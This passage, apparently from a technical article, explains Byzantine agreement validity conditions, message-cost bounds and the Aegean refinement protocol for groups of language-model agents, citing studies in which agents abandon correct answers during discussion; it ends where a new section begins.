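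*External validity* requires the decision, whoever proposed it, to pass a check that any agent can carry out. Blockchains use it when they check, for example, that a transaction carries its owner's signature. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) explains why strong validity would not be enough for blockchains. The machines that run a blockchain each assemble a block of pending transactions, and the correct ones rarely assemble the same block. When their blocks differ, strong validity permits any block, including an invalid one from a faulty machine. Language models that each write their own patch face a similar problem, because two correct models seldom produce identical text.

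External validity doesn't fit the formalism. A validity property is *trivial* if some value is admissible in every configuration, since the agents could then decide on that value without exchanging a message. Suppose the reviewers may adopt any patch that a human maintainer has signed. Formally, each signed patch is admissible in every configuration, so the property counts as trivial. But the reviewers cannot forge the signature, so they cannot produce a signed patch until somebody shows them one. What the faulty agents know also matters, since a signed patch that only a faulty reviewer has received may still be an acceptable decision. Civit and colleagues sketch an extension, which they describe as incomplete, to record which inputs the faulty agents know and which decisions an agent can derive from the inputs it has seen.

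The choice of check therefore matters. If the only check is that the tests pass, and an empty patch passes them, a group can satisfy external validity by always adopting the empty patch.

### A silent agent may only be slow

Some reasonable-looking validity properties are impossible for any protocol to satisfy, because an agent never knows which configuration it is in. Suppose reviewers 1, 2 and 3 have exchanged proposals and reviewer 4 has sent nothing. Reviewer 4 may have crashed, in which case the configuration contains reviewers 1, 2 and 3. Or reviewer 4 may be correct but slow, and one of the others may be faulty while acting exactly like a correct reviewer.

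Civit and colleagues capture this uncertainty with a relation between configurations. Two configurations c and c′ are *similar*, written c ~ c′, if they share at least one agent and every shared agent makes the same proposal in both. With four reviewers, [1: merge, 2: revise, 3: reject] is similar to [1: merge, 2: revise, 4: merge], because reviewers 1 and 2 propose the same verdicts in both. It is not similar to [1: reject, 2: revise, 4: merge], because reviewer 1 proposes a different verdict there.

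If the faulty agents stay silent in a run, the decision in that run must be admissible in every similar configuration. This applies, for example, to any protocol that guarantees agreement and termination under partial synchrony with four reviewers and one fault.

1. In one run, reviewers 1, 2 and 3 are correct and reviewer 4 is silent throughout. Termination requires reviewer 1 to decide at some moment, say on v.
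2. In another run, reviewers 1, 2 and 4 are correct. Reviewer 3 is faulty but behaves exactly as it did before, and the network holds back everything to and from reviewer 4 until reviewer 1 has decided.
3. Reviewer 1 receives the same messages at the same times in both runs, so it decides on v in both.
4. The value v must therefore also be admissible in the configuration that consists of reviewers 1, 2 and 4, whatever reviewer 4 proposes.

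Waiting longer does not help reviewer 1, because under partial synchrony the network may stay slow for longer than any timeout the reviewer chooses. The same argument applies to any pair of similar configurations.

This leads to the *similarity condition*. For every configuration c of exactly n − t agents, there must be a value that is admissible in all configurations similar to c, and some algorithm must be able to find it. In symbols, there is a computable function Λ (lambda) with

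> Λ(c) ∈ val(c′) for every c′ ~ c.

Correct-proposal validity fails this condition for the four reviewers. Suppose reviewer 1 proposes "merge", reviewer 2 "revise" and reviewer 3 "reject", while reviewer 4 is silent. The first row below shows the configuration if reviewer 4 is faulty, and the other rows are similar to it.

| Configuration | Admissible under correct-proposal validity |
|---|---|
| 1: merge, 2: revise, 3: reject | merge, revise, reject |
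| 2: revise, 3: reject, 4: revise | revise, reject |
| 1: merge, 3: reject, 4: merge | merge, reject |
| 1: merge, 2: revise, 4: merge | merge, revise |

No verdict appears in all four rows. If the reviewers decide on "merge", reviewer 1 may be faulty and reviewer 4, who was slow, may have wanted "revise", in which case no correct reviewer proposed "merge". The same problem arises with "revise" and "reject". Therefore, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that these four reviewers will choose a verdict proposed by a correct reviewer, and rewriting the prompts or adding rounds of discussion won't change that.

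Whether agents can guarantee correct-proposal validity depends on the number of possible values. A value is safe if at least t + 1 of the n − t proposals received are for it, because at most t of its proposers can be faulty. If no value has that many, then, as in the example above, all the proposers of any given value may be faulty, and the silent agents may just be slow and have proposed something else. With m possible values, some value is certain to have t + 1 proposers only if n − t > mt, or n > (m + 1)t. Four reviewers can therefore guarantee correct-proposal validity with two verdicts and one fault, but with three verdicts they need a fifth reviewer.

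### What four reviewers can guarantee instead

Adding a fourth possible outcome, "no verdict", solves the problem without a fifth reviewer. The resulting condition is called *intrusion tolerance*, which Constantinescu and colleagues describe as an addition to strong validity. It requires the group to decide on either a correct agent's proposal or a special value meaning no choice. Once three proposals are in, the reviewers adopt any verdict that appears in two of them, and otherwise decide on "no verdict". At least one of the two reviewers who proposed an adopted verdict must be correct, so the condition is met. "No verdict" is itself a decision that all correct reviewers agree on, so the program can pass the change to a human at once.

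Convex-hull validity can also be achieved for a single score. Suppose the three proposals received are 4, 5 and 6. If the reviewer that proposed 6 is faulty and the silent one would have proposed 4.5, the admissible range is 4 to 5. If the reviewer that proposed 4 is faulty and the silent one would have proposed 5.5, the range is 5 to 6. Only 5 lies in both ranges, and it also lies in the range for every other similar configuration. The middle score is therefore a safe decision even if the reviewer that proposed 5 is faulty.

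Four reviewers are not enough in general to agree on two scores at once, such as risk and effort. For convex validity in two dimensions on asynchronous networks, Constantinescu and colleagues give the limit t < n/4, so tolerating one fault requires at least five agents.

The reviewers still have to agree on *which* three proposals they received. Reviewer 1 may have heard from reviewers 2 and 3, and reviewer 2 from reviewers 3 and 4. *Vector consensus* is the task of agreeing on a list of n − t proposals with their senders. The list may include faulty agents, but if it includes a correct agent, it must show that agent's true proposal. Civit and colleagues build a protocol for it with digital signatures:

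1. Each agent signs its proposal and sends it to all the others.
2. Once an agent has n − t signed proposals, it assembles them into a list and attaches the signed messages as proof.
3. The agents run an existing Byzantine consensus protocol, called Quad, on these lists. Quad accepts only lists whose proofs check out, and it makes all correct agents decide on the same list.

Their general protocol, Universal, adds one step, in which every agent applies Λ to the agreed list and decides on the value it returns. This value is always admissible, because Λ returns a value that is admissible in every configuration similar to the list. The run's actual configuration is one of these, since the list contains the true proposal of every correct agent on it.

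When n > 3t, Universal works for every validity property that meets the similarity condition, so the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. A designer who wants a different property can keep the protocol and replace only Λ. For strong validity, Λ returns the most common proposal on the list, and for weak validity it may return any proposal on the list. Civit and colleagues also give a version of vector consensus that uses more messages but no signatures, so solvability does not depend on signatures.

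In a group of language models, ordinary code can carry out all of these steps, so the guarantee depends on the code and the number of faulty agents, not on how well the models negotiate.

### Why three reviewers can guarantee nothing useful

Civit and colleagues prove that only trivial validity properties are solvable when n ≤ 3t. This result applies to a group of three reviewers, one of whom may be Byzantine (n = 3, t = 1).

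Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 are correct and decide on "reject" while reviewer 3 is silent. Then reviewers 1 and 3 must also decide on "reject" in any run where they are correct and reviewer 2 is silent, whatever they propose. If they could decide on "merge", a Byzantine reviewer 1 could behave towards reviewer 2 as it did in the "reject" run and towards reviewer 3 as it did in the "merge" run. While the network delayed the messages between reviewers 2 and 3, reviewer 2 would decide on "reject" and reviewer 3 on "merge", which would violate agreement.

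Next, suppose all three reviewers are correct but reviewer 2 is slow. Reviewers 1 and 3 cannot distinguish this run from the one in which reviewer 2 was silent, so they again decide on "reject". All three proposals were arbitrary, so "reject" is admissible for every combination of three proposals. By similarity, it is also admissible whenever only two reviewers are correct, so the property is trivial.

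This result shows that weakening the validity condition does not let a smaller group tolerate a faulty agent. Even weak validity, which applies only when no agent is faulty, requires four reviewers to tolerate one faulty agent under partial synchrony. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n equals 3f* (2019) explains the number with a version of the quorum argument that counts honest parties. Any three replies from four reviewers include at least two of the three honest reviewers' replies, which is a majority of the honest reviewers.

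### When every message arrives on time

On a synchronous network, a silent agent must be faulty, so it can't be mistaken for a slow one. Correct-proposal validity is therefore easier to achieve, but it still fails if every agent proposes something different.

No protocol can guarantee agreement, termination and correct-proposal validity when n agents make n different proposals and one of them may be faulty. Suppose a protocol did, and consider a run in which all the agents are correct. They decide on some value v, which must be the proposal of some agent i. Now consider a run in which agent i is faulty but sends the same messages. The other agents receive what they received before, so they decide on v again. But none of them proposed v, because all the proposals were different, so the decision violates correct-proposal validity.

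The proof holds even if no message is delayed or lost and no agent contradicts itself. Signatures do not help, because agent i signs its own proposal in both runs. The proof also implies that no protocol could have guaranteed success in the number-agreement games of Berdoz and colleagues once they added a Byzantine agent. The games counted only agreement on a number that an honest agent held at the start as a success, and all the agents could start with different numbers.

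In *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, Civit and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test for synchronous networks. One configuration *contains* another if removing some agents from the first, without changing the remaining proposals, gives the second. A decision must be admissible in every configuration that the actual one contains, because any of the removed agents may be faulty even if they behaved correctly. Containment is a narrower relation than similarity because it can remove agents but cannot add a slow one.

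The *containment condition* requires an algorithm that finds such a common admissible decision for every configuration. If the agents can sign messages, a non-trivial property is solvable on a synchronous network exactly when it meets this condition. Without signatures, n > 3t is also necessary. The proof that the condition suffices uses *interactive consistency*, a synchronous relative of vector consensus in which the agents agree on a list of all n proposals. The agents then apply a fixed function to the list, as in Universal.

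The table compares the group sizes that follow from these conditions, with m ≥ 2 for the number of possible proposals.

| Validity property | Synchronous, with signatures | Synchronous, without signatures | Partial synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | n > t | n > 3t | n > 3t |
| Strong | n > 2t | n > 3t | n > 3t |
| Correct-proposal | n > mt | n > mt and n > 3t | n > (m + 1)t |

Even with signatures, strong validity cannot be guaranteed when two of four reviewers may be faulty. If two propose "merge" and two propose "reject", either pair could be the correct one. Strong validity requires "merge" in one case and "reject" in the other.

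The last row follows from the same counting argument, except that all n proposals are now available. With four reviewers and three possible verdicts, at least two reviewers always agree, so on a synchronous network the group can guarantee that the decision came from a correct reviewer. If the designer adds a fourth verdict, such as "split into smaller changes", the proof above shows that this guarantee no longer holds. Neiger's *Distributed Consensus Revisited* also studies this requirement for decisions of more than one bit and derives a necessary condition for meeting it when failures are arbitrary.

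### The cost in messages

Under partial synchrony, every non-trivial validity property requires the correct agents to send more than (t/2)² messages in the worst case, with t/2 rounded up. Researchers already knew this bound for strong validity, and Civit and colleagues extended it to all non-trivial properties.

The proof assumes that fewer messages are enough and derives a disagreement. It takes t to be even and t/2 agents to be faulty. Each faulty agent behaves correctly, except that it ignores the first t/2 messages it receives and sends nothing to the other faulty agents. If the correct agents send at most (t/2)² messages in total, at least one faulty agent, Q, receives no more than t/2. In a second scenario, Q is correct, and the agents that sent it messages in the first scenario are faulty and send it none. There are still fewer than t faulty agents, and Q receives no messages, yet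 it must eventually decide on some value v.

Because the property is not trivial, there is another run in which Q is silent and the others decide on a value other than v. In a third run that combines these two, Q is correct but all its messages are delayed. Q still decides on v and the others still decide on the other value, which violates agreement.

In the synchronous case the adversary can't use such delays, and any visible fault allows the group to fall back on a default decision. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* nevertheless proves a lower bound of t²/32 messages. It first establishes the bound for weak validity, then shows that a protocol for any other non-trivial property can be turned into one for weak validity without extra messages. The construction uses two sets of n proposals that lead the given protocol to different decisions. An agent proposing 0 enters its proposal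 from the first set, an agent proposing 1 enters its proposal from the second, and the agents choose 0 or 1 based on the resulting decision. Relaxing validity therefore reduces the number of messages by at most a constant factor, unless validity becomes trivial. The bound also holds for external validity if the protocol can reach two different decisions in runs without faults.

For four reviewers with t = 1, the bound is negligible, since it requires only more than one message. With t = 100, it requires more than 2,500 messages under partial synchrony. Universal with signatures needs on the order of n² messages, which matches the bound when t is a fixed share of n. But each message may carry a list of n − t proposals, so the total volume of data grows as n³. Civit and colleagues also give a version whose volume grows only as n² log n, but its running time grows exponentially. *Partial Synchrony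 for Free*, by Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues (2024), presents further upper bounds for Byzantine agreement.

On synchronous networks, some protocols need the full amount of communication only when many agents actually fail, because their communication is proportional to n times the number of actual faults. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) proves that this is impossible on asynchronous networks, where any protocol that terminates with probability 1 needs communication on the order of at least n + t².

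### Networks of unknown type

A designer may not know in advance whether the network will be synchronous. Constantinescu and colleagues study protocols that must work in either case, without the agents being told which one applies. They allow up to tₛ faulty agents if the network is synchronous and up to tₐ if it is asynchronous, where tₐ ≤ tₛ. Because some runs may be asynchronous, they let protocols use randomness and require termination only with probability 1.

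They find that a non-trivial validity property is solvable if and only if the group is large enough and the property satisfies an adapted similarity condition. To tolerate tₛ faults on a synchronous network and tₐ on an asynchronous one, the group size n must exceed 2tₛ + tₐ if the agents can sign messages and 3tₛ if they cannot. With tₛ = 2 and tₐ = 1, the group needs at least six agents with signatures and seven without. The similarity condition covers both the configurations that the observed one contains and those that include slow agents missing from the observed one.

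On a synchronous network with signatures, a group can satisfy weak validity even if all agents but one are faulty. But if the protocol must also work on an asynchronous network, even one where no agent is faulty (tₐ = 0), the group can tolerate only fewer than n/2 faults on the synchronous network.

The case of two agents shows why. Each must be able to decide alone, because the other may have crashed. On an asynchronous network, both may be correct but have their messages delayed, so the decisions they make alone must match, whatever they propose. If the network delivers only the first message on time, the sender cannot tell whether it arrived, so it decides as before, and the receiver must agree with it. Repeating this argument for each further message shows that the decision stays the same even when all messages arrive. The two agents therefore always decide on the same value, whatever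 they propose, so the validity property must be trivial. For larger groups, the proof has each of the two agents simulate half of the group.

Constantinescu and colleagues show that the requirements are sufficient by again separating collection from choice. The agents first agree on a set of at least n − tₛ proposals, each paired with its sender, and then apply a fixed function to that set. On a synchronous network, the set always includes every correct agent's proposal.

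The theorem assumes that the possible proposals can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as texts and verdicts can. It can fail when proposals are arbitrary real numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the only rule is that if all correct agents propose the same number, they must not decide on it. If all agents share a random real number, each can decide on that number immediately, unless it equals the agent's own proposal, in which case the agent never decides. A match has probability zero, so the protocol terminates with probability 1, without any messages and even if all but one of the agents are faulty.

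Constantinescu and colleagues leave open what protocols could achieve if they were allowed to violate their requirements with some small probability, and they expect that such protocols could tolerate more faults. For correct-proposal validity, the proof with n different proposals limits how small that probability can be. In the run without faults, either some agent's proposal wins with probability at least 1/n, or the group sometimes decides on a value that nobody proposed, which also violates the condition. An adversary that controls the agent whose proposal is most likely to win, and has it behave correctly, therefore makes the group violate the condition with probability at least 1/n. Four reviewers with four different verdicts can thus promise a correct reviewer's verdict with a probability of at most 75 per cent. On a synchronous network, they can reach 75 per cent by first agreeing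 on the list of proposals and then drawing one with a shared random number that nobody could predict.

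## Agents that revise their answers

Ruan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* that a group of language models should not treat a majority as a decision. In their example, three agents work on a mathematics problem whose right answer is 13, and they first answer 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, the first agent notices a mistake in its own working and changes its answer to 13, so the majority moves from 17 to 13 in one round.

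The quorum argument for the four reviewers assumed that a correct reviewer backs only one verdict. Here the first agent backs 17 and then 13, so two majorities that share a member can still support different answers. Ordinary software could prevent this by recording each agent's first answer as its vote and ignoring later ones. The three agents would then permanently settle on 17, which would satisfy agreement, termination and validity but be wrong. Classical consensus can handle agents that revise their answers only by discarding any improvement that the discussion brings.

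### Requirements on quality

Ruan and colleagues therefore include quality in the specification. They assume a *quality oracle*, a function Q that takes a task and a solution and returns a number. Better solutions get higher numbers, and the same input always gets the same number. The agents have no access to Q, which is included only so that the requirements can refer to quality.

The group also needs a standard to meet. A *majority optimal solution* is the best solution, as measured by Q, that the members of a simple majority produce when each solves the task alone. If three agents working alone write repair plans of quality 2, 5 and 9, the majority of the first two agents has a best plan of quality 5, and any majority that includes the third agent has a best plan of quality 9.

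Three requirements replace the classical ones:

- *Refinement termination*: some correct agent eventually outputs a solution. This replaces termination, which obliges every correct agent to decide.
- *Refinement validity*: every output is at least as good as some majority optimal solution. This replaces classical validity, which would accept a proposal from the weakest agent.
- *Refinement monotonicity*: if the group outputs s′ after s, then Q(s′) ≥ Q(s) for the task at hand. This replaces agreement, so the group may output several different solutions as long as quality never falls.

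Refinement validity is a weak requirement because of the word "some". With plans of quality 2, 5 and 9, the group may output the plan of quality 5. For any odd number of agents, the lowest quality it allows is the median of their individual solutions. In the opening example, the first two agents form a majority whose best solution is 17, so the group may output 17. With three agents, the requirement guarantees the right answer only if at least two of them would find it alone, and in that case a plain vote among all three would also produce it. Ruan and colleagues, however, present the requirement as a lower bound that real systems can exceed.

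Monotonicity is a safety property because an agent violates it at a definite moment, when its second output is worse than its first. Someone can prove the violation from a log only if there is a way to judge which output is better.

### The Aegean protocol

Ruan and colleagues designed a protocol called Aegean to meet these requirements under partial synchrony. It tolerates only crash faults, which they call *fail-stop* faults, and an agent that reasons forever without answering counts as crashed. A quorum is a simple majority. They give the limit on failures as (N − 1)/2 rounded up, where N is the number of agents, but this is correct only for odd N. For even N the limit has to be rounded down, because with four agents, for example, rounding up would allow two failures and the remaining two agents would not be a majority.

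The protocol runs as follows:

1. The agents elect a leader, which needs votes from a quorum. If the leader goes silent, they elect another.
2. The leader sends out the task. Each agent solves it alone and returns its solution with its reasoning. The first quorum of replies forms a *refinement set*.
3. The leader sends this set to all the agents. Each agent stores it, reads the solutions and returns a revised one. The first quorum of revised solutions forms the next refinement set, and the step repeats.
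4. After each round, a decision engine checks whether the leader may output a solution.

The leader may output a solution from one round only after it has a quorum of replies from the next round. Those replies show that a quorum of agents has stored the earlier set. If the leader then crashes, its successor asks a quorum of agents for their stored sets and continues from the most recent one. The two quorums overlap, so the successor cannot start from anything older than the set that contained the output.

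The user can add two conditions. The *similarity threshold* α is the number of solutions in a set that must match. The *stability horizon* β is the number of consecutive rounds the match must last. For free text, both conditions require a test of whether two solutions mean the same thing.

With α and β both set to 2, the opening example could continue like this:

| Round | Answers | Answer with two or more backers | Consecutive rounds |
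|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17, 17, 13 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 13, 17, 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 2 |

A group that stopped at the first majority would have answered 17. With β = 2, the change in round 2 resets the count, and the group outputs 13 after round 3. But the rule only measures whether an answer persists, and a wrong answer can persist too. If the third agent had switched to the other two agents' answer in round 2, the group would have output 17 one round sooner.

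The termination proof does not account for these thresholds. It shows that a leader with a live quorum can output something after two rounds of refinement. But if the majority alternates between 17 and 13, no answer lasts two rounds, so a leader bound by β = 2 outputs nothing. Ruan and colleagues set a limit of five rounds in their experiments. Such a limit matters in practice because most failures in the number games of Berdoz and colleagues came from groups that never converged.

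### Speed and accuracy

Aegean saves time by cancelling unfinished work once enough agents' answers have matched for long enough, so it doesn't have to wait for the slowest agent. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. Ruan and colleagues compared Aegean with a baseline that waits for every agent in every round and takes a majority vote at the end. The table gives average times for a group of GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

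| Problems | Aegean | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) | 8.0 s | 49.2 s |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 13.8 s | 57.2 s |
| AIME | 26.4 s | 72.5 s |
| IMO (olympiad mathematics) | 198.8 s | 543.6 s |

With models on their own hardware, the speed-up ranged from 1.2 to 20 times, depending on the problems, the load and the baseline's round limit. Accuracy was nearly the same as the baseline's: 97 against 98 per cent on GSM8K, 60 per cent for both on AIME, and 47 against 49.5 per cent on IMO. The best single model scored 93 per cent on GSM8K, 46.7 per cent on AIME and 18 per cent on IMO.

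Raising the stability horizon β from 1 to 2 increased accuracy on GSM8K from 85 per cent to about 98 per cent. Raising it to 3 or 4 took more time but did not improve accuracy further.

These results are evidence that Aegean makes discussion faster. They are weaker evidence that discussion is worthwhile, because the main comparison does not include a plain vote on the agents' first answers. The comparison between β = 1 and β = 2 comes closest to testing this, and it shows a gain, but the extra round also gives each agent another attempt at the problem, which can help even if the agent sees no one else's answer.

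### The assumption behind the proofs

Both safety proofs depend on an assumption called *reasoning refinement*. Let S be a set of solutions with their reasoning, and R(S) the solution that an agent produces after reading them. Then

> Q(R(S)) ≥ Q(s) for every s in S.

An agent that reads several solutions therefore always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Monotonicity follows because every solution in round 3 comes from an agent that read the whole set from round 2, so it is at least as good as anything the leader could have output from that set. Validity follows because the first set contains solutions from a majority, and every later solution is at least as good as the best of those.

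This assumption is much stronger than the claim that discussion tends to help. If it held, one correct answer in the set would make every agent answer correctly in the next round. The opening example violates it, because the second agent saw the answer 13 and the reasoning for it and still answered 17.

To test the assumption, Ruan and colleagues had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, exchange solutions and reasoning with a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the exchange.

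| Problems | Llama before | Llama after | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| MMLU | 43 | 79 | 62 | 63 |
| AIME | 3 | 54.4 | 70 | 72 |

The weak model improved greatly and the strong one lost nothing on average. Ruan and colleagues take this as justification for the assumption, but their figures contradict it. DeepSeek-R1 solved 63 of the 90 AIME problems (70 per cent). Llama answered only 49 correctly after reading DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it read a correct solution and still gave a wrong answer at least 14 times.

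Averages can also hide failures. DeepSeek-R1 changed ten of its AIME answers, for a net gain of about two correct answers. It may have corrected two and replaced eight wrong answers with other wrong ones, which is consistent with the assumption. But it could equally have corrected six and changed four right answers to wrong ones, which would violate the assumption.

Another weakness of the test is that it pairs a weak model with a much stronger one, so it reveals little about what happens when the peer is wrong. If Llama had copied DeepSeek-R1 blindly, it would have scored 98, 62 and 70 per cent, a large improvement on every benchmark. Its 79 per cent on MMLU shows that it did more than copy on that benchmark.

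Even rare failures would weaken the guarantee. Suppose each revision has a 99 per cent chance of satisfying the assumption, independently of the others. If three agents each revise four times, all twelve revisions will satisfy it in only about 89 per cent of runs.

### Correct answers lost in discussion

Hao, Wu and colleagues came close to testing the assumption directly in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026). They gave GPT-4o the answers of four peers and controlled how many were right. If the assumption held, accuracy would be 100 per cent whenever at least one peer was right.

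| Peers with the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of four | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
| Two | 61.2% |
| Three | 89.2% |

The model mostly went with the larger camp. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found a similar pattern on logic problems. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer over 97 per cent of the time, but models differed widely when they faced a wrong majority. The assumption therefore seems least reliable when only a minority has the right answer, which is also the only situation in which discussion could do better than a vote.

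Hao and colleagues also ran ordinary discussions among five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 exam questions. The majority was right on 77.35 per cent of questions both when the agents reconsidered their answers alone and when they read one another's reasoning. The averages matched because reading peers' reasoning moved 107 questions from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong. Peers did help in one respect. Agents with a wrong answer and a correct peer switched to the right answer about eight percentage points more often than agents with a right answer switched to a wrong one, after adjustment for how many peers supported them.

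A single wrong message can make an agent abandon a correct answer. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the evidence they needed for a task, then added another agent's draft answer. Of 2,667 answers the models got right without the draft, 297 (11.1 per cent) became wrong with it. The share reached 32 per cent for one combination of model and benchmark. In 77 of 82 cases the researchers examined closely, the model had adopted the exact wrong answer given in the draft.

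Gong and colleagues tried labelling the draft as unverified output from a tool, telling the model to put the evidence first, and letting it answer before it saw the draft. None of these solved the problem. More accurate drafting models passed on fewer errors, but the receiving models still followed some of them. The models tested included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, so the effect is not confined to very small or old models, though the rate could be quite different for today's strongest systems.

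Smaller models can do much worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared ten copies of the same model discussing their answers with ten copies revising their answers alone. On hard arithmetic problems, copies of Ministral 3 8B gave up a correct answer 70 per cent of the time after reading what their peers wrote. The group was right on 20.7 per cent of problems, against 48.3 per cent when its members worked alone.

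Another of their results is directly relevant to stability horizons. When copies of Qwen2.5 7B answered hard exam questions, the average share of agents behind the leading answer was 90.1 per cent with discussion, compared with 81.7 per cent when agents revised alone. However, discussion lowered the group's accuracy from 66.7 to 60.7 per cent. Discussion would therefore count as more successful under a protocol that waits for lasting agreement, even though it produced fewer correct answers.

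Mixing models does not reliably help either. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, grouped two copies of Llama 3.1 8B with the weaker Mistral 7B. On GSM8K, the group's accuracy fell from 82.6 per cent when the agents voted on their first answers to 75.8 per cent when they voted after discussion. Some other mixed groups gained from discussion. Telling the agents to maximise a reward for correct answers did not noticeably reduce how many right answers they abandoned.

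*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) found that testing agents alone did not reveal which ones would keep their answers when a peer disagreed. Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten attempts on more than 97 per cent of texts in a sarcasm test, yet it was the model most easily swayed by one dissenting peer. Larger models were not reliably harder to sway than smaller ones, and some models became more likely to keep their original answer when a peer disagreed.

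The assumption also fails when agents know which of them is the expert. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models fell short of their best member by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, even when told who the expert was, because they compromised between opinions. Compromising also gave them some protection against adversarial members.

### Improvement on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes conditions under which discussion does not improve answers even on average. In the paper's model, an agent assigns a weight to each possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, for every answer it hears, including its own, the agent adds one unit to that answer's weight.

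Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 2 on 13, the right answer, and a weight of 4 on 17. Each answers 13 with probability 1/3, so on average one of the three answers is 13. Each agent then adds 1 to its weight on an answer for every agent that gave it. Its expected weight on 13 is now 3 out of a total of 9, which is still 1/3. The probability of a right answer may rise or fall in any one discussion, but its expected value stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

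A vote can magnify agents' small advantage over chance. If five independent agents are each right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time. In experiments with five copies of Qwen2.5 7B on seven benchmarks, Choi and colleagues found that a vote on the first answers had an average accuracy of 76.9 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent for the best form of discussion and 72 per cent for a single copy.

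This model's weakness is that its agents count answers and ignore reasons, whereas Aegean relies on agents recognising better reasoning. Under different assumptions, *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected accuracy rises if agents also report their confidence, provided that confidence correlates with being right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a vote when one agent's response fits the truth strongly enough.

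Under conditions like these, a designer could require that *expected* quality never falls. This form of monotonicity would be more realistic, but it would not guarantee that a particular second answer is better than the first.

### Outputs that cannot be taken back

Since no agent can consult the quality oracle, Aegean's leader cannot pick the best solution in a set and must rely on how many answers match and how long they stay the same. It cannot safely remove bad solutions either. Gong and colleagues found that deleting wrong drafts raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points on a database task, but deleting right ones lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points across the benchmarks they tested. For the gains from deletion to match the losses, an error detector would need to be right about 66 per cent of the time when it flags a draft on the database task, and 94 per cent of the time on one set of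 questions.

Some tasks come with a usable check, such as a test suite for a program. Ordinary code can then score every solution and keep the best one so far. This ensures that the kept solution's score never falls, however badly the agents revise, but the solution can still get worse in ways the tests don't measure.

Reading a bad solution can make a real agent's answer worse, contrary to the assumption that an agent always matches the best solution it reads. This makes the restriction to fail-stop faults matter more, because Aegean does not count a member as faulty for confidently sending wrong solutions as long as it follows the protocol. A Byzantine leader could do more harm by leaving good solutions out of the set or outputting any answer it chose.

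Allowing agents to output several solutions suits mathematics problems, where a later answer can replace an earlier one with little harm. Older research on distributed systems has a similar idea. *Topological Characterization of Stabilizing Consensus* (2024) defines *stabilizing consensus*, in which agents may change their outputs a finite number of times but must all end on the same value. Refinement monotonicity does not require agents to settle on one value, so two equally good solutions could replace each other forever without violating it.

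For the four reviewers, a second output may come after the change has already been merged. Aegean's main loop stops after the first output, but if a leader outputs "merge" and then crashes, its successor can continue from the stored set and output "reject". Monotonicity allows this if "reject" is the better verdict, but uniform agreement rules it out. A designer can avoid the problem by letting the agents refine their answers first, then running a classical consensus protocol once on the results and waiting for its decision before merging.

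## Agreement on meaning

A classical consensus protocol counts two values as equal only if they are identical, character for character. Language models that reach the same conclusion rarely write the same sentence, so a protocol that looks for three matching answers may find three different answers with one backer each. The designer therefore has to define which differences matter. Let same(x, y) be the chosen test. *Semantic agreement* then requires:

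> For all i and j in C: same(dᵢ, dⱼ), or dᵢ = ⊥, or dⱼ = ⊥.

Agreement is exact if same(x, y) means x = y, and approximate if it means |x − y| ≤ ε. Sentences need a different test, and all the available tests are incomplete.

### Tests of sameness

Suppose three reviewers comment on a change:

- Reviewer 1: "Merge. The fix stops the crash in the parser."
- Reviewer 2: "Merge. The parser no longer crashes with this patch."
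- Reviewer 3: "Merge. The fix stops every crash in the parser."

Reviewers 1 and 2 mean the same thing. Reviewer 3 makes a stronger claim, and a maintainer who believes it might close other bug reports that are still valid.

The simplest test of agreement is whether all the agents chose the same *fixed label*. If all three reviewers chose "merge", they agree. The test is exact and takes little computation, but it doesn't cover their reasons, which may contradict one another.

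A *structured record* adds fields, such as the verdict, the files affected and the evidence cited. Software can compare each field exactly, but the comparison misses anything that has no field. Each extra field is also another place where the records of agents that mean the same thing can differ, for instance if one cites line 40 and another cites lines 38 to 42.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar texts similar lists. Software compares two texts by treating their lists as directions in space and measuring the angle between them. Rewording a text changes the angle little, so this comparison works for reviewers 1 and 2. But replacing "the crash" with "every crash" may also change the angle little, even though it changes the meaning.

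*Word overlap* is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. If "merge" is excluded, the comments of reviewers 1 and 2 share two words out of twelve, a score of 0.17, and those of reviewers 1 and 3 share six out of seven, a score of 0.86. In this example, word overlap gives the wrong result for both pairs.

A *model acting as judge* can in principle detect the word "every" and disregard the rewording. But its output may vary from one call to the next, so two correct agents that consult it may get different answers. Text in the proposals can also cause it to give a wrong answer.

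Nechepurenko and Shuvalov observe that meaning shifts by degrees. A yes-or-no test of whether two texts agree in meaning therefore needs a threshold. Unlike with equality, text A can be within the threshold of B, and B within the threshold of C, while A and C are too far apart. The designer must decide whether such a chain counts as agreement.

### A protocol that certifies meaning

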